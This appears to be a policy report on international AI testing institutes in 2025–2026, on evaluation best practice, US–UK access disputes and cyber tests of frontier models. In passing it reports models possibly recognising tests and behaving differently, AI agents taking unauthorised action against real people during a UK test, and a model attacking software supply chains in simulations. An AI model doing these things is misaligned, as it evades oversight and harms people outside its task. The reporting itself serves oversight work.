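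Much of the remaining advice addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators must score every model the same way, but may vary the prompts if they want to find out the best a model can do. That distinction would have helped the three institutes in 2024. Evaluators should also compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample, keep full logs, and start with small runs to catch faults.

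The most exact rule concerns the practice of adjusting prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. Evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets. They explore with a handful, typically two to five, tune the prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions, and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final score. They must not look at this last set while tuning. Otherwise they may fit their prompts to the very questions they report on, and the score will overstate what the model can do elsewhere. (The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.)

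The guide does not cover agents in any depth, and it omits attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the design of new tests. The British and American institutes did much of their most important work in these areas. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, although that was one of the four priorities of 2024. The members plan to work on agents next.

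Even within the guide's narrow scope, the members have not settled whether cheaper, cut-down versions of a test count as good practice, or what evaluators with little money should do first. No one yet has a reliable way to tell how often a model recognises a test and behaves differently without saying so.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that individual members have published to some of the other questions. The Network has not agreed on any of them as guidance. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding material that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. France's advises evaluators with few resources to identify the decision a test will inform and to begin with light tests. Singapore's explains how to test a whole product and not just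 the model inside it.

### American participation and the "middle powers" in 2026

The US body took part in the Network in 2026, at least early in the year. In February, NIST published the San Diego conclusions and announced that CAISI would keep arguing for American interests in the Network's discussions, including at the AI summit in India. The July guide draws heavily on a NIST draft on automated testing and cites a joint British and American paper on reading test logs. The members still counted the United States among the ten that month. The published accounts of the Seoul meeting do not list who attended, so it is unclear whether American officials were there.

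Meanwhile, the British government was looking for more partners. In a speech on 28 April 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Liz Kendall explained why she planned to work with "middle powers", meaning countries with real strengths in technology but without the weight of the United States or China. Kendall (2026) said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power and that Britain needed more leverage. She proposed that the partners invest together in parts of the AI industry where they have an advantage, and work together on resilience and AI security. She insisted that none of this weakened the relationship with Washington.

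Her only dated promise on AI security was that the Network would publish its best practice in July, and it did. But the Network is a different group from the middle powers. It includes the United States, while Germany, one of the middle powers Britain has named, is not a member in its own right. The guide also doesn't address access to models, which was the more pressing problem in 2026 because a testing method is of little use to a government without a model to test. Anthropic had let the UK institute test Claude Mythos, but most governments could not examine it.

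Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) called the Network a loose group "not designed for political action" and described the United States as a member "on paper". It still thought the Network worth strengthening, so that members could share threat information and send teams across borders in a crisis. It also advised middle powers to negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies need these countries' trust as customers and have their own interest in preventing widespread disruption.

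## How cooperation with Washington changed after the US body was renamed

On 3 June 2025, six months before the Network dropped "safety" from its name, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). British and American testers kept working together. But the White House took a growing interest in who could test American models, and in September 2026 news outlets reported that it had asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had examined them.

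### The first renaming, June 2025

The renamed US body, CAISI, kept much of its old job. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took this view in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

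Lutnick presented the renaming as more of a break. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to be the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. This seems to leave less room for dangers that are harder to demonstrate, such as people losing control of an AI system.

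The department also gave CAISI several tasks more to do with international rivalry. CAISI would compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track how widely people adopt foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' models. The test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fits these tasks well.

The US body's job in 2023 included coordinating with similar institutes in allied countries, but the 2025 statement doesn't mention this. Its only remaining international tasks are to ensure American "dominance" of AI standards and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The second task could apply to Britain, but the UK institute has no regulatory powers and so gave CAISI little to guard against. The two bodies' subjects had also become more similar, since the UK institute had made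 its own shift towards security four months earlier.

### The technology agreement of September 2025

During President Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. They agreed to advance the partnership between CAISI and the UK institute by working on measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. The 2024 memorandum had also included staff exchanges.

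The deal was tied to progress on a separate trade agreement. In December 2025 newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal because of disagreements over trade. The testers still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven months later.

### The US body in 2026

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job in April 2026 within days of starting, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since filled in as acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to increase its funding.

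The US body has also stopped publishing its findings. In August, members of Congress began to ask why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly ceased. The partnership is now harder for outsiders to follow because they can no longer compare what each body found. They also depend more on the UK institute to publish joint work, as it did with Kimi K3.

By 12 October 2026 the US body had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, so the name does not mean the body now works only on systems far beyond human ability.

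The more important change was in who directs the staff. The news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the body. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

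Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The worry is reasonable, and it is more serious now that public reports have ended, because nobody outside government can check whether a finding has been changed.

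There are also arguments for the move. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Others argue that being near the president could bring the body prominence and perhaps money. Both would help, since it has $10 million and no permanent director. A better-connected partner might also be useful to the UK institute, because the decisions that hurt it most in 2026 came from the White House. But British officials would find American findings less useful if they were unsure who had edited them.

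### How the UK institute lost access to new models

The first sign of trouble came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Anthropic's newest models, three days after the company launched Fable 5. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended the models for everyone to comply, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The directive stemmed partly from a dispute over a possible jailbreak. The government later lifted the restrictions, but developers had learned that Washington could cut off a model's users almost overnight.

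On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same underlying model. Mythos keeps the full cyber and biological capabilities and is available only to approved users, while Fable is on general sale (AWS, 2026). The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 to test before the launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that this had not happened with an Anthropic model before and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1.

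Anthropic did not explain the decision. Its launch announcement said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" (Business Matters, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). This wording suggests that the government had some part in deciding who could have the model.

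OpenAI, by contrast, let the UK institute test GPT-6 Astra that week before releasing the model. The Cabinet Office, the British government department that answered for the institute, pointed to this when reporters asked about Anthropic. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, but like the UK institute it still had no access to the newest model, Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

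The White House's role became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. If Cairncross accepted Lutnick's invitation, he was also helping to run the UK institute's American partner.

Politico's report relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

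Which models the request covered is less certain. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to apply to these launches, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the UK institute would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for it behind the scenes. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal.

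### Seventeen days, or at least forty

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access "was restored after 17 days", and others have used the same figure. This is the number of days between the Politico report and the *Telegraph* report. The dates of those reports do not establish when a company stopped or resumed sending models to London.

For Anthropic, the gap had begun by 1 September at the latest, when it released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. The reversal was reported 40 days later. The gap was probably longer at both ends, because testing before release would have had to take place in August, and the company would still have had to deliver a model after getting permission to share it.

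The date of the White House's request is harder to establish. Butcher writes that the White House's order came in September and prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Both can be true only if the order arrived on the day of the launch, or if Anthropic had planned to give the institute the model shortly afterwards. The senior official quoted by Politico said that American review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which would mean the policy began earlier still. It's also possible that Anthropic held back on its own judgement after its models were cut off in June, and that the formal request came later.

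However, the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, although a policy covering every new frontier model should have made it wait for that one too. Both could be true if American officials had already finished with GPT-6 Astra, because the reported request was only that the British go second. The official may also have overstated how consistent the policy was. In either case, saying that "the White House blocked British testing for 17 days" oversimplifies what happened. One company withheld one model for at least 40 days, another shared a model during the same period, and it is unclear what happened to the models launched on 22 September.

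The UK institute also continued testing. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, UK AISI published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, finding that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model was already on the market by then, whereas the dispute was over the period before release.

### Who should test an American model first

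The White House gave two reasons through the unnamed official. The developers are American companies, and the government wants to make sure American systems are secure before the models go to partners. The second reason is stronger. A model that can break into computer networks can also help find weaknesses in them, so a government with early access can repair its systems before others have the same tool. Each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model also adds a place from which it could leak or cause trouble.

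The UK institute had shown that this last risk was real. In August its testers found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The institute itself disclosed the incident and described changes to its security on 1 October. Washington cited the security of American systems, not the British incident, as its reason, but the incident can't have helped Narayan's case.

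The British government avoided criticising either Washington or Anthropic. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, and the Cabinet Office said it was still working closely with the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson also argued for sharing, telling the news site ITPro that the risks cross borders and are too much for any one country to handle. But according to the *Financial Times*, British officials privately feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration.

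The US body has an eighth of the UK institute's funding. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity overall. In 2025 both bodies found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed. If the UK institute has to wait until a model is on sale, developers and their American customers lose some of that help when they need it most. Reviewing a model in Washington first would do Britain little harm, however, if the review were quick and the results were shared.

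Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published before the autumn dispute, objected more broadly that such restrictions do not fully stop a valuable technology from spreading, and that limits imposed just before release do nothing to slow the development of more powerful models. This is a good argument against treating access controls as a safety policy, but it is less effective against the narrower aim of giving American defenders a few weeks' head start.

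Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected more trouble. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that depends on the institute for more than another two years "unserious". The reversal a month later counts against the strongest version of this forecast, though the American interest he described remains.

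### Whether access came back

In September, The Next Web suggested watching whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the UK institute before release. If it did, the withholding of Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. A later test provides evidence about OpenAI rather than Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026), the institute examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days of the tests.

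OpenAI had also given the testers access to its models with the cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the tests, which could therefore measure the models' abilities on tasks they might otherwise refuse. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design.

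GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A set-up error had given the models more initial access than the institute intended. De Zoete said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

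The British carried out a serious test of an unreleased OpenAI model about a month after the reported reversal. The test is good evidence that OpenAI felt free to share the model before release, which matters because the White House had not publicly confirmed the reversal. It does not show whether American officials had examined the model first. If they had, Washington may have kept first access and only stopped making the British wait until after release.

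The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, which is known to have withheld a model. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release at the start of September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its sharing may have been interrupted only briefly, or not at all. This does not show that Anthropic has gone back to its old practice. To show that, the institute or Anthropic would need to publish the dates of a British test of a Claude model released after Mythos 5.1.

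### A legal right to test

Withholding Mythos 5.1 broke no law, because developers share their models voluntarily. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on voluntary sharing "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri focus instead on making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British firms that check AI systems for customers, and to do more research in areas such as tracing what AI agents have done.

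Two legislative proposals from the same weeks had purposes other than creating a right to test each new frontier model before release. Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies running critical national infrastructure. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict its possible precursors.

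Such a law would be hard to write, as Mythos 5.1 shows. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there would have been no British sale to forbid. The law would have had to apply to Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, and require Anthropic to submit the underlying model with its full capabilities for testing before British customers could use Fable.

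Washington would probably object to a British AI testing law. The US body has been instructed since June 2025 to guard against foreign regulation of American technology, so such a law could bring the two partners into conflict. A developer could also decide not to sell in Britain at all if Britain demanded a model and the US asked the developer to withhold it.
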